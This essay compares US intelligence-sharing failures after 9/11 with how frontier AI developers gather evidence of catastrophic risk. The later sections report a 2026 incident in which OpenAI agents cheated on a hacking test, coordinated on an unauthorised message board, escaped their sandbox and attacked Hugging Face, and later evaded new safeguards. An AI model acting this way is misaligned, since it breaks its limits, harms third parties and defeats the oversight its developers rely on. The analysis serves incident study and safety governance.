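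The White House's review of the attempted airliner bombing on Christmas Day 2009, published in January 2010, found that the analysts and watchlist staff who needed the information had been able to get it, but nobody had put it together. The review stressed that this was not another failure of sharing. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence mostly agreed. Its review that May listed 14 failures, most of them failures to search, connect reports or follow up. But the committee also found that the CIA had not distributed some key reporting until after the attempt, and that some FBI analysts could not open relevant reports because their computer accounts were misconfigured.

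The main failure was still in putting intelligence together. By 2009 the government had a center to combine terrorism intelligence, but the committee found that no agency considered itself responsible for tracking every threat. The center then set up a "pursuit group" to follow up fragmentary leads, which came closer to making someone responsible for each case than anything in the 2004 reforms.

### The Boston Marathon

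On 15 April 2013 Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev set off two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon. The explosions killed three people and injured 264, according to *Today's Rising Terrorist Threat and the Danger to the United States* (Gorton, Kerrey and colleagues, 2014), a report by the former 9/11 commissioners.

Russia's security service had warned the FBI about Tamerlan in March 2011, saying he had become a radical and planned to join underground groups in Russia. The Boston task force interviewed him, found no link to terrorism and closed the case that June. The FBI asked the Russians for more information and got none. Four inspectors general reviewed the case together in 2014. They found that a customs officer on the task force had received an alert when Tamerlan flew to Russia in January 2012, but the FBI agent who had handled the case did not remember hearing about the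 trip. The Russians had also warned the CIA, and the watchlist entry made afterward had a variant spelling of his name and the wrong dates of birth.

The inspectors general concluded that the agencies had generally shared information properly, though the FBI could have investigated more thoroughly the first time. American officials said after the bombing that Russia had held back intercepted conversations in which Tamerlan discussed jihad. Boston's police commissioner, Edward Davis, told Congress that he had not known about the Russian warning, although some of his officers served on the task force.

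So the clearest failure to share was by a foreign service, which chose what to pass on and was beyond the reach of American law. Inside the United States, the weak point was again follow-up. The Russians had predicted Tamerlan's trip, and it should have prompted someone to reopen the case. It is very hard to say whether a second look would have uncovered the plot, since he returned nine months before the bombing.

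### The Capitol attack

On 6 January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Joe Biden's election victory. Many had discussed violence openly online. GAO's *Capitol Attack* (2023) found that all ten agencies it examined had identified possible threats beforehand, but that the FBI and Homeland Security had not fully processed or shared everything they received.

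Homeland Security's intelligence office issued no intelligence report on the threats until 8 January. The department's inspector general found that some of the office's staff had become hesitant to report what they saw online because they had been criticized for their work on the 2020 protests in Portland. Their hesitation had some basis, since most angry posts about politics are lawful speech. But it meant that the office reported little about an event that worried its own collectors.

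The Capitol Police also had trouble passing warnings up to their leaders. On 3 January their intelligence unit wrote that "Congress itself is the target", near the end of a long assessment that was otherwise less alarming. On 5 January the FBI's office in Norfolk, Virginia, circulated an online post urging people to come to Washington ready for war. A joint report by two Senate committees (2021) found that this warning reached the Capitol Police's intelligence staff but not the chief of police.

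Each agency had enough information to justify a warning, and much of it was publicly available online, so a lack of access explains little of the failure. The agencies failed to assess that information and clearly explain their conclusions to the people who decided how many officers to deploy.

### The dispute over fusion centers

In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations harshly criticized fusion centers in a bipartisan report. Subcommittee staff had read the reports the centers sent to Homeland Security over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. Department reviewers had cancelled 188 of 610 drafts, many because they contained nothing useful or might have broken privacy rules. Of the 386 unclassified reports the department published, only 94 had any connection with terrorism, and some of those repeated news stories or information the FBI had already sent.

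The investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped disrupt a plot. They also could not establish what the centers had cost. Homeland Security's estimates of its support since 2003 ranged from $289 million to $1.4 billion. Some of the money paid for flat-screen televisions and sport utility vehicles.

The department called the report out of date and misleading. It objected mainly that the subcommittee had looked only at what the centers sent to Washington, not at how they used information from Washington to help local police. Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the subcommittee's parent committee, also rejected the report's conclusion. The centers' defenders cited cases such as Najibullah Zazi's, in which Colorado's center had helped analyse evidence.

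The objection is partly fair, because warning police about threats is a large part of the centers' job. But the FBI was already investigating Zazi when Colorado's analysts joined in, so his case does not show that a center can find a plot. The centers' defenders were also slow to produce better evidence. In 2016 Homeland Security's annual assessment declared that the network had reached its "full operational capability" but also concluded that it still needed measures to show what individual centers achieved.

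Some of the centers' work also duplicated that of other offices. GAO's *Information Sharing* (2013) compared five kinds of local intelligence office in eight urban areas and found 91 cases of overlap in analysis, such as two offices writing reports on the same subject for the same readers. A second report can be valuable, but not if both offices base their analysis on the same FBI bulletin.

### Three leaks

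Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks more than 250,000 State Department cables and several hundred thousand military reports in 2010. Many of the cables came from a database that the State Department had opened to users of the Defense Department's Secret-level network, partly in response to the post-9/11 demand for sharing. Manning, who was stationed near Baghdad, could therefore read and leak a cable from the embassy in Iceland.

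Manning copied files onto a disc labelled as a Lady Gaga album without triggering an alert. The Army learned of the leak only because Manning confided in a stranger online, who reported it. The Markle Foundation's design combined wide access with controls and logs, but the government provided the access long before it finished the rest.

At Manning's sentencing, the general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage from the leak said he knew of nobody named in the files who had been killed as a result. But the leak embarrassed foreign officials who had spoken frankly to American diplomats. Some may have been more guarded afterwards, though any review would have struggled to measure that.

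Edward Snowden's access had more to do with his job as a contractor administering computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii. In 2013 he gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance. The House intelligence committee later estimated that he had taken 1.5 million documents, a figure he disputes. NSA officials told NPR that many of the documents he leaked had been on an internal site where analysts could read and discuss them, and that moving such files had been part of his work. Administrators can often get at files even under a strict need-to-know rule, because they maintain the computers that enforce it.

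Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted Top Secret documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects to an online chat group. The leak became public in April 2023. He needed access to the network but had no need to read the intelligence on it. The Air Force's inspector general found that his unit had encouraged technicians to attend intelligence briefings to help them understand the mission, which blurred this distinction.

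Supervisors had caught Teixeira looking at intelligence more than once and told him to stop, but they did not share everything they knew with security officials. The inspector general believed the leak could have ended months earlier if any one of several people had reported everything they knew.

| Leaker | Why the material was within reach | What officials closed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Manning, 2010 | The State Department had shared its cables widely | The State Department took its cable database off the Secret network; the Pentagon stopped most users from copying files to discs and drives |
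| Snowden, 2013 | He administered the systems | The NSA began requiring two people for some sensitive tasks and planned to cut its system administrators by 90 percent |
| Teixeira, 2023 | He maintained the network, and his unit was lax about need-to-know | The Pentagon shortened distribution lists and tightened control of Top Secret material |

In 2011, President Obama also ordered agencies to set up programmes against "insider threats" and to monitor classified networks more closely. This was a sensible correction, since monitoring lets officials catch misuse without deciding beforehand who might need a document. But the follow-through was patchy, and in 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access.

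Removing the cables from the Secret network was a less targeted measure, because many soldiers and officials had no access to a Top Secret network where they could still read them. Only Manning's leak can be blamed mainly on the reforms, and the government responded by withdrawing some of the information the reforms had made available.

### More reports than anyone could read

The reforms gave analysts more to read in the same amount of time. In *Top Secret America* (2010), Washington Post reporters Dana Priest and William Arkin estimated that 854,000 people held Top Secret clearances and that analysts were producing 50,000 intelligence reports a year, so many that officials routinely ignored a large share. Michael Leiter, director of the National Counterterrorism Center, told the Senate after the Christmas Day attempt that each day his staff reviewed thousands of names and added more than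 350 people to the watchlist.

Most leads were worthless because real plots are so rare. Between July 2004 and November 2007, the FBI recorded about 108,000 possible threats, suspicious incidents and watchlist encounters. The Justice Department's inspector general reported that the overwhelming majority had no connection with terrorism, although the system led the bureau to open more than 600 investigations in roughly the last 15 months of that period. Someone still had to review each of the others, which left less time for work such as a second interview with a man like Hasan.

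Overload also weakens accountability. An agency that sends everyone thousands of reports can later say that it shared the important one, and the recipients can say that they couldn't reasonably have noticed it.

### The effects on privacy

A mistake in a shared database can affect a person in many more places than a mistake in a local file. In 2004 an FBI agent accidentally put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, on the no-fly list by ticking the boxes on a form the wrong way round. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport in January 2005, and the State Department later revoked her visa. She sued in 2006, but only in 2014 did a federal judge establish what had happened and order the government to correct its records.

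Another court ruled the same year that the government's procedure for challenging a place on the no-fly list was unconstitutional, partly because it did not tell people why they were listed. ODNI reported that by 2016, Americans who challenged a listing could see the unclassified part of the evidence against them. People listed because of classified intelligence still have to challenge evidence they cannot read.

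Sharing also changes how long the government keeps information about people it does not suspect. Under rules from 2008, the National Counterterrorism Center had to discard other agencies' data about Americans within 180 days unless it found a link to terrorism. In March 2012, the Attorney General extended the limit to as much as five years. The Christmas Day case was one of the main arguments for the change, because information that seems irrelevant when collected may match a later report, though the same reasoning would justify keeping almost any information about anyone.

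Some officials collected information they should have left alone. One of the fusion center drafts that Homeland Security cancelled was about a Muslim community group's reading list. Reviewers stopped it, as they were supposed to, but a local officer had already spent time writing up lawful reading as a possible threat.

### What counts as success?

The arrest of Najibullah Zazi in September 2009 is probably the best case for the reforms. The NSA was monitoring an email address in Pakistan that an al-Qaeda courier used, and saw a message from someone in the United States urgently asking for advice on making explosives. The NSA told the FBI, which identified the sender as Zazi, an airport shuttle driver in Colorado, and followed him when he drove to New York. He later admitted that he and two friends had planned to blow themselves up on the subway. In January 2000, by contrast, the NSA had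 Hazmi's surname but did not try to identify him because no other agency had asked it to.

Even this case shows the risks of sharing. New York police detectives showed Zazi's photograph to an imam they used as a source, who tipped Zazi off. Zazi abandoned the plot, and the FBI had to arrest him sooner than it wanted. In July 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, used the case as an example of what monitoring foreigners' communications could achieve. Erik Dahl's theory would attribute the success to good collection, but it also required quick sharing.

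Officials' counts of foiled plots are a poor guide to whether the reforms worked. After Snowden's leaks, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, credited its surveillance programmes with helping to disrupt 54 plots or other terrorist activities around the world. Under Senate questioning, he accepted that only 13 had any connection with the United States, and that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had been crucial in perhaps one or two. The oversight board found no case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation.

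*Building on Clues* (2010), a study by Kevin Strom and colleagues, looked at 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. In more than 80 percent of the foiled plots, the first clue came from the police or the public rather than from intelligence agencies. That finding supports giving local police a way to report what they see, and perhaps supports the fusion centers too. But public records seldom show whether it took a later report from another agency to turn the first clue into an arrest.

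The watchlist offers stronger evidence, because we can check directly whether information now reaches the people who need it. The FAA's no-fly list had 12 names on 11 September 2001, and Gorton and colleagues put its successor at more than 20,000 in 2013. The National Counterterrorism Center checks every visa applicant against its classified database, and the government keeps checking people after issuing their visas. If the CIA had nominated Mihdhar under this system, he could hardly have obtained a new visa in June 2001 and flown to New York three weeks later. The Christmas Day case shows how much the system depends on such nominations.

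The absence of another attack on the scale of 9/11 in the United States is only weak evidence that the reforms worked, because such attacks were rare before them. Suppose that without the reforms one would occur every 25 years on average. The country would have had a 37 percent chance of going 25 years without one. If the reforms halved the risk, the chance would be 61 percent. Someone who initially thought it equally likely that the reforms had halved the risk or done nothing should become only about 62 percent confident that they had worked.

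Even that modest gain in confidence cannot all be credited to information sharing. Airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors, passengers learned to fight back, and American forces killed Bin Ladin and destroyed much of the organisation that had sent the hijackers. A plot may also fail because the bomb does not go off. On Christmas Day 2009, the agencies had the relevant reports, but only the bomber's failure to detonate his device and the passengers' intervention prevented a disaster.

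## Who inside an AI developer combines the evidence of catastrophic risk?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three companies accept that their models could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out major cyberattacks or acting outside human control. Inside each company, the evidence about these dangers is spread over many teams, as the evidence about the 9/11 hijackers was spread over many agencies. But a company's chief executive can order every team to share its evidence, while nobody below the president could give that order to the CIA, the FBI and the State Department.

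### Tests, system cards and internal use

Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks well. The finished model is a large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A model can work as an agent, using tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Many models write out their reasoning as they go, in text that researchers call the chain of thought.

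Developers check models with safety evaluations. Capability tests measure how much damage a model could do, for example by breaking into a computer. Alignment audits check for behaviour the developers did not want, such as cheating or deceiving users. Testers often switch off a model's safeguards during capability tests to see what it could do without them. They therefore run it in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet and the company's other systems.

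When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing the tests and safeguards. But its staff often use the model before then to write code or do research, which is called internal deployment, and some models are never released to the public. A model can also do harm during internal deployment, before outsiders have any document about it.

### Where the evidence sits

Companies divide the work differently, so the table shows only a typical arrangement.

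| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What restricts access |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test results | Evaluation team | The model is unreleased |
| Alignment audits | Alignment researchers | Examples may reveal training methods |
| Interpretability findings, from studying a model's internal workings | Interpretability researchers | The work requires the weights |
| Odd behaviour during training | The team running the training | Secrecy about training methods |
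| Monitoring of internal use | Safety or security staff | The records contain colleagues' unpublished work |
| Security logs | Security team | They can reveal weaknesses and passwords |
| Reports of customer misuse | Misuse investigators | Customers' privacy |
| Outside testers' results | The testers and the evaluation team | Confidentiality agreements |

Most of these restrictions have good reasons. A rival that learned how a company trains its models could copy the method, and anyone who stole the weights would have the model itself. Some companies have built something close to compartments. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff developing a model code-named Strawberry had to check that colleagues were inside the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared offices. This protects trade secrets, but a safety researcher outside the project would not hear about a problem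 inside it.

Legal privilege can restrict the sharing of information after an accident. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI's lawyers respond to OpenAI's most serious incident, according to OpenAI. In the United States, such an arrangement can let a company withhold the experts' analysis from its opponents in court. The underlying facts are not privileged. Circulating the analysis widely may weaken the company's claim to privilege, so its lawyers have a reason to limit who reads it.

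Scattered evidence is dangerous because a catastrophe usually requires several things to go wrong at once. Suppose an accident will happen if, and only if, a model can attack other computers, tends to break rules when it gets stuck, and is running unmonitored. If each condition independently has a 10 percent chance of being true, the chance of an accident is 0.1 percent. Three teams then each discover that a different condition is true. Each team, knowing only its own result, would put the risk at 1 percent, which it might find tolerable. Anyone with all three results would know that the accident was going to happen.

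### The official bodies

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company, is supposed to bring the evidence together. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risk, the group receives a report on a model's dangerous capabilities and, if they are serious enough, another on its safeguards. The group assesses the capabilities and safeguards and advises OpenAI's leaders. It can recommend against a launch, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees this process, and OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied.

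OpenAI also has a head of preparedness, who is closer to the daily work. When the company advertised the job, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the person hired would run capability tests, set risk thresholds and decide when a model needed more safeguards or restrictions.

Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" had to decide whether a model needed stronger safeguards and whether the safeguards were good enough. They first read reports from the teams and comments from other staff and outside experts. After deciding, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Employees could report suspected breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously.

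Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and gave a larger role to risk reports. A system card mostly presents test results one after another, while a risk report is supposed to combine all the evidence into an overall judgement. In a pilot report published in October 2025, Anthropic considered whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work. It drew on capability tests, alignment audits and monitoring, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion.

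Google DeepMind relies on a safety case, a written argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, a governance body has to accept the safety case before Google releases the model. The company extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. An earlier version of the framework named three councils that might give such approval, so outsiders could not tell which would decide in a particular case.

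So each company has a person or group that can stop a launch, at least on paper. But they mostly work from reports that teams write for a particular decision, such as a release. If a researcher notices something strange between decisions, it will reach them only if somebody thinks it is important enough to pass on. Outsiders can read the policies and system cards, but they rarely see the internal reports and cannot tell what a team left out.

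Boards are even further from the evidence. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in November 2023, said in 2024 that its members had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, replied that an outside review had found that the old board had not dismissed Altman over safety concerns, but his reply did not address what the directors had been able to see.

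### Three warnings before the Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of skill at attacking software, and were looking for ways to cheat on it. OpenAI had intended them to work separately, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Nearly all of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that only a small number of its staff used.

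OpenAI had its first known warning more than six weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, does not name the team, describe what the team did next or identify anyone it told. The report admits that "some early signals" could have led OpenAI to respond earlier. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, says that those signals should have led it to do so.

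The second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected agents scanning the company's research network. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using an internal software service both as a message board and as a route into the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. This was an understandable mistake, because a hacking test naturally produces activity that looks like hacking, so an alert from it is easy to dismiss.

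A week later, the agents generated so much traffic that the software service broke down. Responders examined it on 5 July and found that someone had taken administrator-level control. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and told the manufacturer about the flaw. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or realise why communication between agents mattered. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again and had set up a new board.

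The late May sighting probably never got from the team that made it to the security staff. The failure in early July is stranger, because OpenAI's own responders had identified the message board eight days earlier, yet the leaders of the next response did not know about it. This resembles what happened to the Phoenix memo at the FBI. Different people may have handled the two alerts, or the June finding may have been in a file nobody opened. OpenAI has promised to keep reviewing how its staff handled these signals.

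Even if the leaders had known about the board, they might not have stopped the tests. The responders who knew about it in June let the test continue. They would have needed a reason to see the board as a threat rather than a curiosity, and other teams had the best reasons.

### The week after the attack

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, Hugging Face blamed an "autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the attackers had reached its data. By then, OpenAI's security staff had known for twelve days that the company's agents had seized control of one of its own services. This gave OpenAI good reason to check whether it was responsible, though it did not prove that it was, since many other people run AI agents.

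OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack on Hugging Face while responding to a separate problem. On 19 July its security tool detected unusual use of credentials belonging to the internal software service, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. The next day, they found credentials for Hugging Face among files the agents had stored on another company's platform. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face also reported that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already brought in the FBI by then.

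Each company therefore held only part of the evidence. Hugging Face had traces that pointed to OpenAI, and OpenAI had the agents' records of what they had done. One conversation about passwords connected the two, four days after the public disclosure and eight weeks after the first sighting. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

### Evidence that nobody had put together

Other teams at OpenAI had information that would have made the message board look much more serious. Before the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors to read the chains of thought in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work. It did not run them on the evaluations involved in the attack, even though those evaluations lacked the safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products. Whoever managed the monitoring, for example, presumably knew about this gap.

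OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, because the company had already used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising such behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, which the staff on call in June did not do.

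A second piece of evidence was in the model's training records. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed them and found that, as one training run went on, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and shared data through channels they were not supposed to use. Some had been rewarded for doing so, which would have taught the model to do it again. Apparently nobody had measured these trends before the attack. Researchers told METR that the models had been creating improvised message boards since at least May, but they were interviewed during the investigation and may only have learned this after the attack.

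The third piece of evidence was about the test itself. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its targets were impossible to attack in the required way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The company had trained its research model to be highly persistent, then gave it tasks that it could complete only by cheating.

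By early July, all three conditions in the earlier example were true at OpenAI. Responders had seen agents take over an internal service, so the agents were clearly able to attack other computers. Another team had watched them break the rules, and the tests had no monitors reading the agents' reasoning. OpenAI has not described anyone who knew all three facts. Greg Brockman, the company's president, later wrote that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* argued that this line deserved more attention than it got. Brockman was probably right, but the responders on 5 July already had fairly direct evidence of those capabilities.

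The Safety Advisory Group might have been the place to combine these facts. According to OpenAI's report, the group and the board committee reviewed the investigation and the repairs. The report does not mention anyone telling them about the May sighting or the June and July alerts. There was also no launch to trigger a review, because the model was for internal research. The Preparedness Framework covers internal agents that represent a substantial advance, but the report does not make clear whether the group had assessed this one.

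OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents. A security engineer might see a compromised server that needs rebuilding, while an alignment researcher would see a model that had learned to ignore its instructions and would do so again after the rebuild. OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted the tests.

### Warnings from employees

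Well before the attack, two employees emailed OpenAI's top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures in response.

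The Times saw the messages, which makes its account stronger than one based on memory alone, though the employees were anonymous and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. If the report is right, the warning reached people who could have acted on it and they decided that the schedule mattered more, so stovepiping does not explain this part of the failure.

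According to the same report, Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions. Employees said Altman was not closely involved. Delegating this work is reasonable in a large company, but Altman, who as chief executive has the final say on launches under the Preparedness Framework, may depend on others to tell him about security problems.

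Warnings from outside the company also had trouble getting through. In September 2026, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chats on a compromised device. Their report sat in OpenAI's official reporting system until one of them, Patrick Wardle, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. FBI staff had similarly worked around their own computer system.

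The volume of data was part of the problem. The Decoder, summarising interviews by Reuters, reported that OpenAI often runs many evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data they produce. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, AI systems now sort almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a human analyst sees them. That may be the only practical way to handle so many alerts, but a mistake by the sorting system could hide a warning from everyone.

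### The new rules

After the incident, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

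OpenAI is also writing down which teams must respond to signs of misalignment (its term for models acting against their developers' intentions) and who may stop a run or approve restarting it. This comes close to naming a case owner, provided one person is responsible for each incident. Otherwise, several teams could respond with nobody in charge, as in the search for Mihdhar.

The first results were mixed. In September 2026, OpenAI's latest model got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review of older records found other unauthorised access that no one had noticed. The company paused training of its most advanced models. Later that month it announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised security concerns. This is the clearest example of evidence from staff stopping a launch, but it came after two months of public criticism,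 when ignoring researchers would have been unusually damaging to the company.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days between late July and mid-August. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages to their authors, and estimated from this that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Many of the records were incomplete, so the records captured only a little over 90 percent of what the agents did there. This is good independent evidence of what the agents did.

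It tells us much less about what OpenAI's staff knew. The company set the scope, which excluded its safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. The agreed period began on 26 June, so it left out the sighting in May. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within the period, but METR did not examine how OpenAI had handled them, and almost all of the records it saw were from 7 July or later. That is probably why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period OpenAI had asked about as 7 to 13 July. Outsiders must therefore rely mainly on OpenAI's own account and on what employees have told journalists to learn what happened inside the company.

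OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the terms. It removed some details about how the research model was trained and limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR said the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

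The investigators had far too much material to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. METR found several errors in the analysis agents' work and expected that there were more. It could not rule out that these agents had deliberately misled it, though it noticed no case of this.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on LessWrong, an online forum, objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require this after serious incidents. METR itself had proposed a broader inquiry,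 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wanted outsiders to find out whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, which it thought could take weeks or months.

METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it acknowledged that the risk of discouraging them from inviting outsiders again had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions. American intelligence agencies have a similar problem with foreign services such as the BND.

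## What do competing AI developers tell each other about danger?

Frontier AI developers compete, but they train similar models by similar methods and sometimes hire the same firms to test them. When one company discovers a dangerous capability or a faulty test, its rivals may well have the same problem. The largest American developers have agreed to share some information about these problems privately. They also publish some of it, and learn more from outside testers and from staff who know people at rival companies.

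### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that six companies support: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards)
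- threats from outsiders who want to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, attacking computers or acting autonomously

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) states that members may use information they receive only for safety and security, such as designing tests or improving safeguards. They may not use it to build a more capable product, though engineers cannot easily forget what they read in a rival's report.

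The agreement leaves out every developer outside the Forum, including xAI and the Chinese companies. The Forum said in early 2026 that it wanted to try sharing with some non-members. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online comment, points out that the agreement's full text is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how anyone enforces it. The comment also suggests that a private channel could still help, because a company's lawyers and press officers might let rivals see research that they would not let the company publish.

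The Frontier Model Forum said in a February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In May it said these exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements". It gave no figures and described no particular exchange, so outsiders cannot tell whether any member has used their information-sharing agreement to warn the others that its own model had behaved dangerously.

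Companies have an obvious reason to cooperate against people who copy their models. A blog post, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese "distillation". In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. All three companies were victims of the copying, so sharing this information didn't require any of them to admit a mistake.

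### Tests, system cards and personal contacts

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, did as well as or better than Anthropic's models on many tests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but also made them less useful.

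A competitor has little reason to overlook flaws and may test for problems that the developer had not considered. But the exchange involved only two companies and models that were already on sale. It could not have revealed what was happening inside either company, and OpenAI's agents were running inside OpenAI when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026. In the summer of the exchange, Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's general access to its models, accusing OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing.

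Every developer, including those outside the Forum, can read system cards, but some are published only after the model is available. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Developers also choose what to include, and may leave out training details that would explain why a model misbehaved.

Informal contact can be much faster. Researchers change employers and meet at conferences, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Before the 2025 agreement, the Forum used such connections to arrange for researchers at other companies to hear about jailbreaks Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. But private conversations depend on who knows whom and usually leave no record, and confidentiality agreements may forbid staff from discussing what their counterparts need to know.

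### Two attempts to keep score

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including one to share information about risks with other companies and governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

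The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. Four of the questions concerned information sharing:

| Question | Companies that scored a point |
|---|---|
| Does the company belong to a body for sharing information? | 16 of 16 |
| Does it share information with other companies? | 9 of 16 |
| Does the body share information about risks? | 7 of 16 |
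| Does the company share non-public information with governments? | 2 of 16 |

All 16 companies got the first point because they had joined a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues found no clear evidence that its members exchanged information about risks through it. Most of the seven companies that scored on that question did so through the Forum.

These scores measure what companies say in public, so they are a poor measure of what companies share privately. A company that warned a rival in confidence, without disclosing it publicly, would get no credit. The evidence also predates the Forum's agreement. The Forum's six members had the six highest scores, but they are also among the largest and most closely watched developers, so membership may not explain their scores.

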